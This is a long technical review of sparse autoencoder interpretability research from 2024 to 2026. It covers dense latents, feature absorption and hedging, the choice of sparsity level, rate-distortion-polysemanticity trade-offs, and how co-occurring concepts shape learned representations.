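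Results from random networks are less able to explain evidence that a network uses a latent, such as the effect of Bricken and colleagues' Arabic latent on the model's output. A random network predicts text so badly that Heap and colleagues see no point in measuring how much of its performance an autoencoder preserves, so a latent for "Stark" can't help such a network predict what comes next. The frozen autoencoders are a more serious challenge to this evidence, because they worked on a trained network and the soft-frozen one edited facts as well as a fully trained one. Researchers would need tests of use on which full training clearly beats these baselines to support the claim that sparse training finds the directions a network uses.

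## Frequent but meaningful features, 2024 to 2026

Nobody has a list of the true features of ordinary text, but researchers can list many facts about a position in a board game and check whether a sparse autoencoder finds them. Some of these facts are true much of the time. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used two small transformers, one trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million random games of Othello. In Othello, players place black and white discs on an 8 by 8 board and turn over the discs they trap. The transcripts list only the moves, so a model must infer where the pieces are. Earlier studies had shown that both models do this.

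Most of the properties on the list say that a certain piece is on a certain square, which gives 768 properties for chess and 128 for Othello. Karvonen and colleagues trained over 500 autoencoders for each game and scored them in two ways. For "coverage", they found the latent that best predicted each property and averaged these latents' F1 scores. F1 combines precision (how often the property holds when the latent is active) with recall (how often the latent is active when the property holds). For "reconstruction", they used 1,000 games to find every latent that indicated some property with at least 95% precision, then tried to rebuild the boards of another 1,000 games from those latents alone. The best scores were:

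| | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The gap between trained and random networks is much wider than the one Heap and colleagues later found for text. They suggest this is because a concept such as "serendipitous" is rare in language, while a useful chess concept such as a knight fork, in which one knight attacks two pieces at once, need not be rare in chess. They didn't count knight forks, though. A simpler explanation is that a random network can pass on a token's identity, which is enough for a latent like "Stark", but can't work out where the pieces are from a list of moves.

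The rules of the games give a rough idea of how common the properties are. A chessboard holds at most 32 pieces, so the average chess property is true in at most 4% of positions. An Othello board holds about 34 discs on average over a full game, so the average Othello property is true in about 27% of positions, well above the 10% threshold for a dense latent. The autoencoders still rebuilt Othello boards better than chess boards, so they could recover frequent properties.

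Coverage is harder to compare between the games. If all stages of a game count equally, a latent active on every Othello position would get an average F1 of about 0.4 without distinguishing anything, while the same kind of latent in chess would get at most 0.08. The 0.52 for Othello is therefore less impressive than it looks.

The difference between 0.48 and 0.85 in chess suggests how the autoencoders covered common properties. Usually no single latent matched a property such as "knight on f3", but several latents together did. A latent can have high precision for the knight while being active in only some of the positions that contain it, such as those with a certain arrangement of pawns. So an autoencoder can cover a common property with several rarer latents, none of which stands for the property itself.

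### Why sparse autoencoders have dense latents

Autoencoders for language models don't always split common things up in this way. They usually also have some dense latents, which seems odd for a method that rewards sparsity. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, explained in 2025 why the usual penalty permits them. If latent *i* is active on a share *f_i* of tokens, then

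$$L_0 = \sum_i f_i$$

so a penalty on L0 controls only the average frequency. One latent active on half of all tokens costs the same as 500 latents active on 0.1% each. If the dense latent reduces the reconstruction error more than the 500 rare ones do, training will favour it.

To discourage dense latents, the team added a term that grows with the square of the frequency. Up to a constant factor, the penalty becomes

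$$\sum_i f_i\left(1 + \frac{f_i}{f_0}\right)$$

where *f_0* is the frequency at which the extra term matters as much as the original one. With *f_0* at 10%, the latent active on half of all tokens costs about six times as much as the 500 rare ones. On Gemma 2 9B, this removed most dense latents and made reconstruction only slightly worse.

It is harder to tell whether the new penalty removed anything meaningful. In all the autoencoders the team tested, the more frequent latents tended to have lower auto-interpretability scores. When the team weighted each latent's score by its frequency, the penalty had a neutral or positive effect on the average. They recommend this weighting because an autoencoder could otherwise get an excellent average score by using a few thousand dense latents to rebuild the activations and devoting all the rest to particular pairs of tokens.

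But Smith and colleagues weren't sure that removing dense latents was right. The penalty might divide each one into several rarer latents that are just as hard to interpret. A commenter on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the part of their post about this penalty, objected that the dense latents might together span a space that the model uses all the time. Splitting them would then raise the scores but make the dictionary a less accurate description of the model. The team replied that this was plausible.

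Some dense latents have bad explanations. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) lists latents that are active on more than 90% of tokens. One has a published label about climate change and its impacts but is active on over 96% of tokens, so the label must be wrong or badly incomplete. That doesn't show that the latent itself is meaningless.

### Removing the dense directions

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether dense latents are an accident of training. They trained an autoencoder on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, found the subspace spanned by its dense latents, and set the activations' components in that subspace to zero. Then they trained a new autoencoder on what was left. If training tends to produce dense latents whatever the data, the new autoencoder should have learned dense latents in other directions.

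Very few dense latents came back after their subspace was removed, but they did come back when the subspace of an equal number of ordinary latents was removed instead. The results were similar for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. The number of dense latents settled early in training and did not fall with more training.

This is good evidence that dense latents reflect something in the activations, but not that what they reflect has a meaning, because any direction in which activations vary on most tokens could have the same effect. Sun and colleagues needed separate tests for meaning.

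They also noticed that dense latents tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions. For each latent, they calculated the cosine similarity with every other latent, once for the encoder weights and once for the decoder weights, multiplied the two similarities, and took the highest product. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens had a product above 0.9. Two nearly identical latents would also produce a high value, but Sun and colleagues checked and found none.

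The pairs make sense if the model has a quantity that can be positive or negative. A latent can't be negative, so the autoencoder needs one latent for each side of zero. If the quantity is positive on half of all tokens and negative on the rest, each latent will be active about half the time, and being active will indicate only the quantity's sign.

Dense features don't always form opposite pairs. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports none among the ten densest features in a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts what a network's layers compute instead of rebuilding their activations. The researchers had plausible interpretations for six of these features, mostly to do with grammar and punctuation, such as commas or words unlikely to end a sentence. They were a little surprised that such dense features existed, since they had expected training to split them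 into rarer ones with 30 million features available.

### What dense latents track

Sun and colleagues then looked for kinds of dense latent in every layer of Gemma 2 2B, using Google's published autoencoders. They found six, each with its own automatic test:

| Class | What the latents track | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 in size |
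| Context-binding | Apparently, the topic now in focus | More than 75% of the changes caused by steering go the right way |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next token; some regulate the model's confidence | More than 0.2 of the encoder weight in the ten weakest output directions |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 most affected tokens share a first letter |
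| Meaningful-word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | The part of speech predicts activity with a score above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance |
| Principal component | The direction in which activations vary most | Cosine similarity with that direction above 0.75 |

Position latents are the clearest counterexample to the idea that meaningful directions are rarely active. Every token has a position, and a model needs something like position to predict when a sentence will end. One of the paragraph latents did not respond to line breaks that the researchers added only for formatting, so it seems to track paragraphs and not just the newline character.

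Meaningful-word latents appear mostly in the early layers. They respond to a broad group of words rather than to any one part of speech, so verbs alone, for example, predict them badly. Their frequency is also easy to explain, because nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs make up a large share of any text.

The alphabet latents show that frequency is a poor guide to the kind of meaning a latent has. Sun and colleagues found 114 of them in layer 25, of which only 21 were dense. A latent for next tokens beginning with "R" is active on 16% of tokens, while one for next tokens beginning with "Br" is active on 0.6%. Both concern spelling, and the second is rarer because it is more specific.

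The principal-component latents don't support the claim that frequent features are meaningful. One pair in each layer reconstructs most of the direction of greatest variance, and the pair persists in larger or sparser dictionaries. But nobody has a good explanation of what the pair represents, so its class is named after a statistic instead of a concept.

The six classes together cover less than half of the dense latents. Sun and colleagues suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of several rare features. They also warn that the latents may span the right subspace but follow the wrong axes within it. Dense quantities are nearly always active together, so a latent that mixes two of them can be just as useful for reconstruction as one that tracks a single quantity. Some latents, for instance, correlate with both the distance from the last full stop and the distance from the last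 line break. An earlier workshop version, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that the dense subspace stays the same across training runs, although the individual latents change.

### A latent for being unsure

Some dense latents are hard to name because they don't describe the text. In layer 25, about 40% of dense latents belong to the nullspace class. The text that activates them has no obvious pattern, and they mostly promote odd tokens that rarely appeared in the model's training data. They would probably score poorly on an auto-interpretability test.

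Their effect depends on how the model ends its computation. The model first divides the final activation by its overall size, a step called RMSNorm. A matrix then turns the result into a score for every possible next token, and the scores become probabilities. Certain directions in the activation barely affect the scores. If an earlier layer adds a large amount in one of these directions, the activation's overall size grows, so the division shrinks the rest of the activation, including the parts that determine the scores.

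Suppose there are only two possible next tokens, with scores of 2 and 0. The model gives the first a probability of 88%. If adding a component that the matrix ignores doubles the activation's length, the scores fall to 1 and 0, and the first token's probability drops to 73%. That token is still the more likely one, but the probability is spread more evenly between the two. The usual measure of this spread is the entropy of the predictions.

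Sun and colleagues fixed the value of each nullspace direction and measured the change in entropy. Some directions had far more effect than a group of 50 random latents, especially one opposite pair, whose activity also correlated strongly with the model's uncertainty. The effect became much smaller when they repeated the test with RMSNorm's division held fixed, which supports the explanation that these directions act through RMSNorm. Other nullspace latents had almost no effect on entropy and may do something else.

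The latents that do regulate entropy are "used" in the sense defined at the start, because changing them changes the output in the expected way. They can't be named from the inputs alone, although "how unsure the model is" seems a good name once someone has found the mechanism. They are a real example of the difficulty Lewis Smith illustrated with his hypothetical loop counter. It also makes sense that they are frequent, since a model has some degree of uncertainty at every token.

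### Latents that change their subject

Context-binding latents appear mainly in the middle layers. Each seems to have a clear meaning within one text but a different meaning in the next. In a text about a casino, one such latent was active on facts about the casino and another on the search for a buyer. In a different text, the same two latents were active on healthcare and a press conference.

Sun and colleagues tested this by steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model writes. They gave Gemma 2 2B a passage of at least 400 tokens and collected the phrases in it that had activated each latent of a pair. The model then continued the passage once without steering and once steered towards each latent. Another language model judged which latent's phrases each continuation was more like, or marked it unclear. For some pairs, when steering changed the verdict, it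 shifted towards the steered latent about 80% of the time.

They repeated the judging with phrases that had activated the same latents in other texts. For each of the 11 pairs they list, the share of "unclear" verdicts was 2% to 5% with phrases from the same text and 53% to 80% with phrases from other texts. For the casino pair, it rose from 4% to 71%.

One explanation is that the latents work like pointers that track which topic is active. Words like "she" and "here" are similar in that they are common and refer to different things each time, but each follows a fixed rule. If this is right, the phrases that activate a latent across many texts would look unrelated even if the latent had a consistent function.

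The "unclear" verdicts are weaker evidence for the pointer idea than they appear to be. Even if one latent always meant "background information" and the other always meant "recent events", a judge might well call a continuation about a casino unclear because it would look unlike phrases about healthcare. Running the same test on ordinary latents with known, fixed meanings would show how much of the rise in "unclear" verdicts comes from the change of subject. Sun and colleagues accept that the latents could stand for some general property that is hard to describe, and present the pointer idea as a hypothesis. The steering results do show that the directions affect what the model writes about.

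### Dates, temperatures and colours

Some concepts, whether rare or common, are poorly described as "active" because they vary in amount rather than being present or absent. Zero degrees is still a temperature, and the objects in a photograph of a street always have some size.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* found that ages, temperatures, years, days of the week and colours each lie along a smooth shape in Llama 3.1 8B's activations. Similar values are close together, and the days form a loop. The shapes also affect the model's answers. When the researchers moved an activation gradually from the centre of the "Wednesday" tokens to the centre of the "Thursday" tokens, the answer probabilities changed gradually.

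They then trained autoencoders of five designs on the same layer. Most latents responded to a limited stretch of a shape, and neighbouring latents overlapped. None of the designs achieved the best outcome, which would have been a small, fixed group of latents for each shape, all active together and varying in strength like coordinates. With calendar years, many latents responded to the last digit, becoming active once every ten years, and others carried information about the decade.

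The frequency of a latent therefore depends partly on how finely the dictionary divides a quantity. If a quantity has a value on every input, all its values are equally common, and *n* latents divide its range equally, each latent is active on 1/*n* of inputs. With ten latents the frequency is 10%, and with a thousand it is 0.1%. The frequency falls because the researcher trained a larger dictionary, not because anything in the world became rarer. All thousand latents could have clear labels, such as "temperatures around 21 degrees", and someone who looked at them one by one could easily conclude that the model stores a thousand rare concepts.

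To put the pieces back together, the researchers used a model from physics, the Ising model, which describes how the states of many units depend on one another. If *s_i* is 1 when latent *i* is active and −1 when it isn't, the probability of a whole pattern is proportional to

$$\exp\Big(\sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j\Big)$$

The terms *h_i* account for how often each latent is active, and the terms *J_ij* capture the remaining tendency of two latents to appear together or exclude each other. So the procedure sets aside frequency, the statistic the claim relies on, before searching for concepts.

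For colours, days and temperatures, this method grouped the right latents more cleanly than comparing their directions did. Without any labels, it also found groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and one the researchers had not looked for, which tracks the uncertainty of scientific measurements. The researchers still call the method an unreliable workaround, because some latents respond to parts of several shapes.

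### French in a French text

A defender of the claim could reply that how frequent a feature is depends on the texts used to measure it. French is rare in English text and constant in French text, but its meaning is the same in both. Perhaps a latent looks dense only because researchers have measured it on the wrong texts.

A concept's frequency depends on the corpus as well as the concept, which creates a problem for the claim. Suppose a network has a direction for French, perpendicular to all its other directions, with value 1 on a share *p* of tokens and 0 elsewhere. An autoencoder adds the same constant, *b_d*, to every reconstruction, so it can reconstruct the French direction exactly in two ways. If the constant doesn't include French, a latent has to add it whenever it occurs, for an average L1 penalty of *p*. If the constant does include French, a latent has to subtract it everywhere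 else, for an average penalty of 1 − *p*.

When French makes up more than half of the corpus, the sparser dictionary has a latent for the absence of French. When the corpus is entirely French, it has no latent for French, because the constant term supplies the direction without any latent being active. The network and the meaning of its French direction are the same in every case.

The training corpus also affects what autoencoders learn. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained autoencoders for Gemma 2 models on 195,000 clinical questions and answers instead of general text. More of the latents represented medical concepts, and both reconstruction and interpretability improved. When Smith and colleagues continued training existing autoencoders on chat data, the best single latent became better at detecting harmful requests, though a linear probe still did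 better.

Part of the reason may be that common words and rare words both tend not to have latents of their own. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) examined single-token latents in the first layer of GPT-2 small. About two thirds were for tokens ranked between 1,000th and 10,000th in frequency, and only 6% were for the thousand most common. A term such as "myocardial" is presumably much more common in clinical notes than in news articles, so a change of corpus could move it into the range where most of these latents fall.

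In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) describe the worry that autoencoders may learn whatever is frequent and distinct in their training text rather than what matters to the model's decisions. Researchers can correct for some of this when they describe latents. For example, *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) divides how often a group of latents is active on a type of word by how common that type is, so nouns don't stand out merely because they are common. This correction doesn't change which latents the autoencoder learned.

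The defender could still argue that the right corpus is the text the network was trained on. According to superposition theory, frequencies in that text determine which features can share dimensions, so an autoencoder should use the same mixture. That would be a principled choice, and it would settle how rare French is for a given network. But it wouldn't make token position or the network's confidence in its next prediction rare, because both have a value at every token of any text.

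## Concepts that occur together, 2024 to 2026

Some concepts occur together in any corpus. Every text that mentions a poodle mentions a dog, and texts about dogs are more likely than others to mention leashes. Since 2024, researchers have worked out how sparse autoencoders handle such concepts, mostly by using synthetic data whose true concepts they know. Even when the concepts have perpendicular directions and the autoencoder has a latent for each one, the sparsity penalty can stop a latent from activating in some cases where its concept is present.

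### How a specific latent takes over from a general one

Suppose a language model represents the concepts "starts with S" and "is the word *short*" along perpendicular directions of length 1, and an autoencoder has one latent for each. Only the first latent needs to be active on the token "sun", but both need to be active on "short", so the L1 norm of their activations there is 2.

The autoencoder can lower this penalty by turning the second latent's direction halfway towards "starts with S" and switching the first latent off whenever the word is "short". The second latent then reconstructs the activation for "short" exactly on its own, with a strength of √2, or about 1.414. The error doesn't increase anywhere, because "short" always starts with S.

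Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this effect absorption and proved that it lowers the training loss. If both features are active on a share *p*₁₁ of inputs and the general one is active alone on a share *p*₁₀, the average sparsity penalty in their proof is

$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}$$

where δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (complete absorption). The proof lets the absorbing direction grow longer, which most designs forbid. With all directions kept at length 1, the factor 2 − δ becomes 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which also falls all the way to δ = 1, so the conclusion holds.

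In the thunder and lightning example, mixed axes had a lower penalty only if the concepts occurred together often enough. Absorption has no such threshold. If one concept always implies the other, absorption lowers the penalty however rare both are.

Chanin and colleagues tested this by training a four-latent autoencoder on four perpendicular features, one active on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. When the features were independent, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. When one of the 5% features could occur only together with the 25% feature, its latent came to include the direction of the 25% feature as well, and the latent for the 25% feature became active only when that 5% feature was absent. The other two features, which remained independent, were unaffected.

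Absorption doesn't require a strict implication. In another version, 5% of the specific feature's occurrences came without the general one. The general latent's strength was then 0.67 when both features were present and 1.00 when the general feature was alone. Varying the general feature's strength also made absorption partial, because the autoencoder needed the general latent for small corrections.

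### The first letter of "short"

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real model using the first letter of a word, a concept whose every instance they could check. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that listed examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and ended with a word whose first letter the model had to supply. They trained linear probes to read the first letter from the model's activations, then compared the probes with latents from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of autoencoders.

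One latent in layer 3 looked like a detector for words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It was active on most such words but not on "short", although the probe classified "short" correctly and the model could spell it. Instead, a latent for variants of the word "short" was active. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it activated about five times as strongly on this token, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

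They also tested whether the model used this contribution. Removing the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than removing any other latent. When they first took out the part of the latent along the probe's direction, removing the rest had no significant effect. So the latent for a word carried the information about its first letter.

Chanin and colleagues then counted the words for which the probe was right, the main first-letter latents did not activate, and a different latent that aligned with the probe had by far the largest effect. They found such words in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. The rate rose as dictionaries became wider or sparser. It is probably an underestimate, because it excludes cases in which the main latent activates weakly or several latents together produce the effect.

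The absorbing latent correctly activates on "short", which starts with S, but the general latent's exceptions are hard to guess from its label. Someone who read the label "starts with S" would find that it fits nearly all the general latent's activations, and might never look for S words on which the latent fails to activate. The same gap would matter much more in a latent for deceptive behaviour.

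### Too few latents

A wide dictionary makes absorption worse, but a narrow one causes a different distortion. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found that when an autoencoder has too few latents to give a concept its own, it mixes some of that concept into the latents for others. They called this hedging, and it comes from the reconstruction error rather than the sparsity penalty.

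A short calculation shows why. Suppose that the only latent is active exactly when concept A is present, and that concept B has no latent. To minimise the squared error, the autoencoder should output B's average value in each of the two cases. Its constant term therefore includes B with a strength of P(B | not A), and the latent for A adds

$$P(B \mid A) - P(B \mid \text{not } A)$$

Chanin and colleagues trained autoencoders with a single latent on four versions of this problem, with A active on 25% of inputs. The results follow the formula fairly well:

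| How B relates to A | P(B given A) | P(B given not A) | B in the latent, by the formula | B in the trained latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | 0 | None; the constant term has 0.2 of B |
| Occurs only with A | 20% | 0% | +0.2 | About a quarter as much as A |
| More common with A | 20% | 10% | +0.1 | Some under a weak L1 penalty, none under a strong one |
| Less common with A | 10% | 20% | −0.1 | A negative amount; a stronger penalty didn't help |

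A strong penalty helps only in the third case, where mixing B into the latent makes it active on inputs that contain B alone, and so less sparse. The penalty doesn't discourage mixing in the second case, because B never occurs alone, or in the fourth, because a negative amount of B makes the latent less active. When the autoencoder had a latent for each feature, it recovered the merely correlated features correctly.

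In language models, Chanin and colleagues had to measure hedging indirectly. They trained an autoencoder on 250 million tokens, added 64 latents, and trained it on another 250 million. They also continued training a copy without the extra latents. If the old latents had included parts of concepts that lacked their own latents, they should lose those parts once the new latents can represent those concepts. They measured hedging as how far the old latents' directions moved along the new latents' directions, minus how far they moved along random directions.

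For dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 latents, mostly on Gemma 2 2B, this measure was much higher at 4,096 latents and below, and it never reached zero. In one example, one added latent responded to links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most along the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used in such links. This example fits the theory well, but the measure can't establish that what an old latent lost was a separate concept in the model.

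Absorption subtracts the specific concept from the general latent's encoder, while hedging adds it. Matryoshka autoencoders, whose first few latents are also trained to reconstruct the activations on their own, reduce absorption because a general latent that sometimes failed to fire on its concept would reconstruct poorly in the small inner dictionary. However, hedging occurs in this inner dictionary because it is narrow.

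Chanin and colleagues tried to make the two effects cancel by changing how much weight the inner dictionaries get in training. In a toy model with one general and three specific features, a weight of 0.25 gave nearly perfect latents. On Gemma 2 2B, they used five nested dictionaries and gave each one 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. The resulting autoencoders beat both ordinary and standard Matryoshka autoencoders on several benchmarks, but higher weights did better on one benchmark, for reasons they couldn't explain. They also showed that a single weight can't always balance every group of concepts.

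### Too few active latents

A dictionary with a latent for every concept can still mix concepts if it can use only a few latents at a time. *Sparse but Wrong* shows this with five perpendicular features, each active on 40% of inputs, so two are active on average. One of the five tended to occur with each of the others. An autoencoder with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly.

The researchers then set L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct solution. The autoencoder moved away from it, and the latents for the other four features each came to include some of the shared feature. If the shared feature tended to be absent when the others were present, these latents included a negative amount of it. In a language model, a latent for French poetry might similarly include some negative "Harry Potter", because the two seldom appear together.

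A larger experiment used 50 features, with 11 active on average. An autoencoder limited to 5 active latents reached a squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the true features had an error of 4.88 under the same limit. Minimizing reconstruction error therefore favors the wrong dictionary, and so would comparing the two by reconstruction at equal sparsity, which is the usual way to compare designs. Mixing affected every latent when L0 was too low. It also occurred when L0 was too high, but many latents stayed correct.

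Researchers can use this mixing to look for the right L0. A latent that contains bits of many concepts partly lines up with almost any input, even one that doesn't contain its main concept. In the toy data, a measure of this unwanted alignment was lowest at the true L0 of 11. For autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, this measure rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Small groups of latents also did best on over 100 classification tasks when L0 was about 200. Many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100.

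However, there may be no single correct L0. Some of the Gemma latents seemed purer at an L0 of 750 than at 200 and others seemed more mixed, so the limit was perhaps too low for some concepts and too high for others. The experiments still count against the idea that a sparser description is more meaningful, because an autoencoder does best when it is about as sparse as the concepts themselves.

### Rate, distortion and polysemanticity

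In May 2026, Mencattini and colleagues brought these distortions into one framework. They treat an autoencoder as a code and measure three things. The rate *R* is L0. The distortion *D* is the mean squared reconstruction error. Polysemanticity compares each of the *m* latent directions *d_i* with a list of true concept directions *v_ℓ*:

$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(1 - \max_{\ell}\cos^2(d_i, v_\ell)\Big)$$

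A latent contributes 0 to the sum if it points along one concept, and 0.5 if it points halfway between two perpendicular concepts. The list of concepts has to come from outside the autoencoder, so a latent for "thunder plus lightning" could count as pure if the list included storms.

Their most general theorem is that requiring lower polysemanticity can never improve the best achievable rate or distortion. It needs no assumptions about the data, because adding a requirement to any optimisation problem can't improve the best solution. The theorem doesn't quantify any worsening in rate or distortion that the requirement causes.

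To calculate the cost, they simplify the problem:

- The concepts have perpendicular directions and are either present with strength 1 or absent.
- The autoencoder has no constant terms.
- Each latent's direction is a plain sum of one or more concepts, with no fractions or negative amounts.
- A pure latent uses the same direction to detect its concept and to rebuild it. (They prove that this costs nothing.)
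- In the examples, the autoencoder has fewer latents than there are concepts.

For a perfectly monosemantic autoencoder, rate and distortion then have a fixed sum:

$$D + R = \text{average number of concepts present}$$

Each concept that is present adds 1 to the rate if it has an active latent, or 1 to the error if it is missing from the reconstruction. A mixed latent can do better because it reconstructs two concepts while adding only 1 to the rate.

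Suppose there are three concepts *i*, *j* and *k* but only two latents, and both may be active at once. One latent is for *k*. The other could be for *j* alone, or for *i* and *j* together, in which case it is active only when both are present. Write *p_ij* for the probability that exactly *i* and *j* are present, and so on. The joint latent gives a smaller error exactly when

$$p_{ij} + p_{ijk} > p_j + p_{jk}$$

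The left-hand side covers the inputs on which the joint latent avoids an error that the latent for *j* would make, and the right-hand side covers the reverse. For example, let *i* be thunder, *j* lightning and *k* a dog. In both columns below, thunder occurs in 0.95% of inputs, lightning in 1.01% and a dog in 2.03%.

| Percentage of inputs | Usually together | Usually apart |
|---|---|---|
| Thunder only | 0.05 | 0.85 |
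| Lightning only | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Dog only | 2.00 | 2.01 |
| Thunder and lightning | 0.88 | 0.09 |
| Thunder and dog | 0 | 0 |
| Lightning and dog | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| All three | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| **Left-hand side of the condition** | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| **Right-hand side of the condition** | 0.11 | 0.91 |
| **Error per 100 inputs, latent for lightning** | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Error per 100 inputs, joint latent** | 0.16 | 1.76 |

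The joint latent does better in the first column and worse in the second, although each concept has the same rarity in both. In the first column it also has the lower rate, at 2.93 active latents per hundred inputs compared with 3.04. With a third latent, a pure dictionary could rebuild everything, but the rate would rise to 3.99.

Mencattini and colleagues also trained autoencoders on 20 synthetic concepts in six dimensions, where the directions can't all be perpendicular, and found the same trade-off. They conclude that reducing polysemanticity without this trade-off requires different training data rather than a different design or optimiser. In the example, that would mean showing the autoencoder more cases of lightning without thunder. They suggest controlling the meaning of the training data in this way but haven't tried it on a language model.

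### Joint occurrence or correlation?

Chanin and colleagues explained hedging by correlation, meaning that concepts occur together more or less often than chance predicts. Mencattini and colleagues argue that correlation is at best a proxy for joint occurrence. Rewriting their condition shows why. It favors the joint latent when the probability of *i* and *j* together, with or without *k*, is greater than the probability of *j* without *i*, which means that *i* is present on more than half of the inputs that contain *j*.

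A joint latent can have a lower error than a pure latent even when the concepts are uncorrelated. If three independent concepts are present on 60%, 70% and 80% of inputs, a joint latent for the first two gives an average error of 0.46, compared with 0.60 for a pure latent. Pure latents can also do better for correlated concepts. Two concepts that are each present on 1% of inputs, and together on 0.4%, coincide forty times as often as chance predicts and have a correlation of about 0.39. The pure latent still does better because each concept is present on only 40% of the inputs that contain the other.

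The disagreement seems to come largely from the constant term, which Mencattini and colleagues leave out. In the single-latent calculation above, the constant supplies P(B | not A), so the latent for A has to add only P(B | A) − P(B | not A), which is zero for independent concepts. Without a constant, the latent would have to supply all of P(B | A), and even independent concepts would mix. Most real autoencoders have a constant term, so correlation may be the better guide to hedging in practice.

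The choice matters less for rare concepts. If B is present on 0.1% of inputs, P(B | not A) is nearly zero whichever account is right. Two rare concepts also can't occur together more than half the time unless they are strongly correlated.

### A circle of months

Besides causing errors, co-occurrence can give a network's representation a meaningful shape, as Prieto and colleagues found in March 2026. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out words such as "the" and "of". Each of their 1.6 million training examples covered 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and recorded only which of these words appeared. They trained a small network to compress the 10,000 yes-or-no values into a few hundred dimensions and rebuild them.

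If *f_i* is 1 when word *i* appears and *w_i* is the word's direction, the network rebuilds the word as

$$\hat f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\lVert w_i\rVert^2 f_i + \sum_{j\ne i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j + b_i\Big)$$

The sum is the interference from other words. Under the original theory of superposition, it is noise that the network has to keep small or filter out. But if "December" appears in a passage, "Christmas" is more likely to appear too, so a network that gives the two words similar directions can use one as evidence for the other.

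Sports words, proper names and verbs formed separate clusters when the network had 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when training also penalised large weights. One reason they returned is that giving each of 10,000 words its own direction of length 1 requires a total squared weight of 10,000, while keeping only the 200 main patterns of co-occurrence requires 200.

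The twelve months formed a circle in calendar order. January appears with February and December more often than with August, and this pattern was in the word counts before any network learned from them. "Christmas" lay near December and "summer" near the summer months. If a passage names all twelve months, their effects on "Christmas" nearly cancel out.

The network relied on surrounding words to reconstruct "Beatles" and hardly reconstructed it when given the word alone. In real passages, it reconstructed more than half of the variance, and the surrounding words improved the result for 81% of the passages containing "Beatles". The ReLU and the negative constant *b_i* kept the network from producing the word for most passages that mentioned related words but not the band.

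The original argument was that sparse statistics pick out meaning because concepts seldom occur together. These results show that statistics can also carry meaning when concepts do occur together. In the word experiment, the network represents the link between December and Christmas, which comes entirely from the two words occurring together.

However, the experiment started with words, so the network didn't have to discover which things in the text were concepts. A passage of 20 lines or paragraphs also contains many more words than a single token, which makes frequency and co-occurrence much higher than they would be for a language model's autoencoder. The older account still applied to many words. In a network with 800 dimensions, a decoder without a ReLU was good enough for the 522 most frequent words, but 4,073 others needed the ReLU to filter out interference.

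Meaningful geometry also does not always come from co-occurrence. Prieto and colleagues trained another network to give the relative positions of pairs of American cities, with each pair appearing only once. The network arranged the cities as they are on a map because answering required their coordinates. It was 93% accurate when only the directions that encoded the coordinates were kept, and 22% accurate when only those directions were removed.

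If overlap between directions can help or harm, we can learn little about how two latents interact from the angle between them. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, propose multiplying three quantities instead: the overlap of the two directions, how often both latents are active, and the average product of their strengths when they are. Two latents with an overlap of 0.5 that are never active together score zero. They would score 0.005 if both were active on 1% of inputs with strengths of 1, or on 10% of inputs with much lower strengths. In autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M, the more restricted designs reduced overlap mainly between latents that were active together. The sign of the score shows whether two latents reinforce or cancel each other, but not whether this makes the reconstruction more accurate.

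### Pieces of an image

The same concept can also occur in several parts of one image. Vision models divide an image into patches and compute an activation for each, so a dog that fills much of the picture appears in many neighbouring patches. In October 2026, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues argued in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* that ordinary sparse autoencoders miss this because they treat each patch as a separate example. Shuffling the patches of an image would not change the training loss.

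The usual penalty adds up the sparsity cost of each patch separately. In probabilistic terms, this amounts to assuming that each patch contains its concepts independently of its neighbours. The activations of DINOv2, an image model, violate this assumption. A patch's neighbours predicted its activation better than the same number of patches from elsewhere in the image did. In the autoencoders, one latent would cover part of a staircase or lawn, leaving holes, and other latents would cover the rest.

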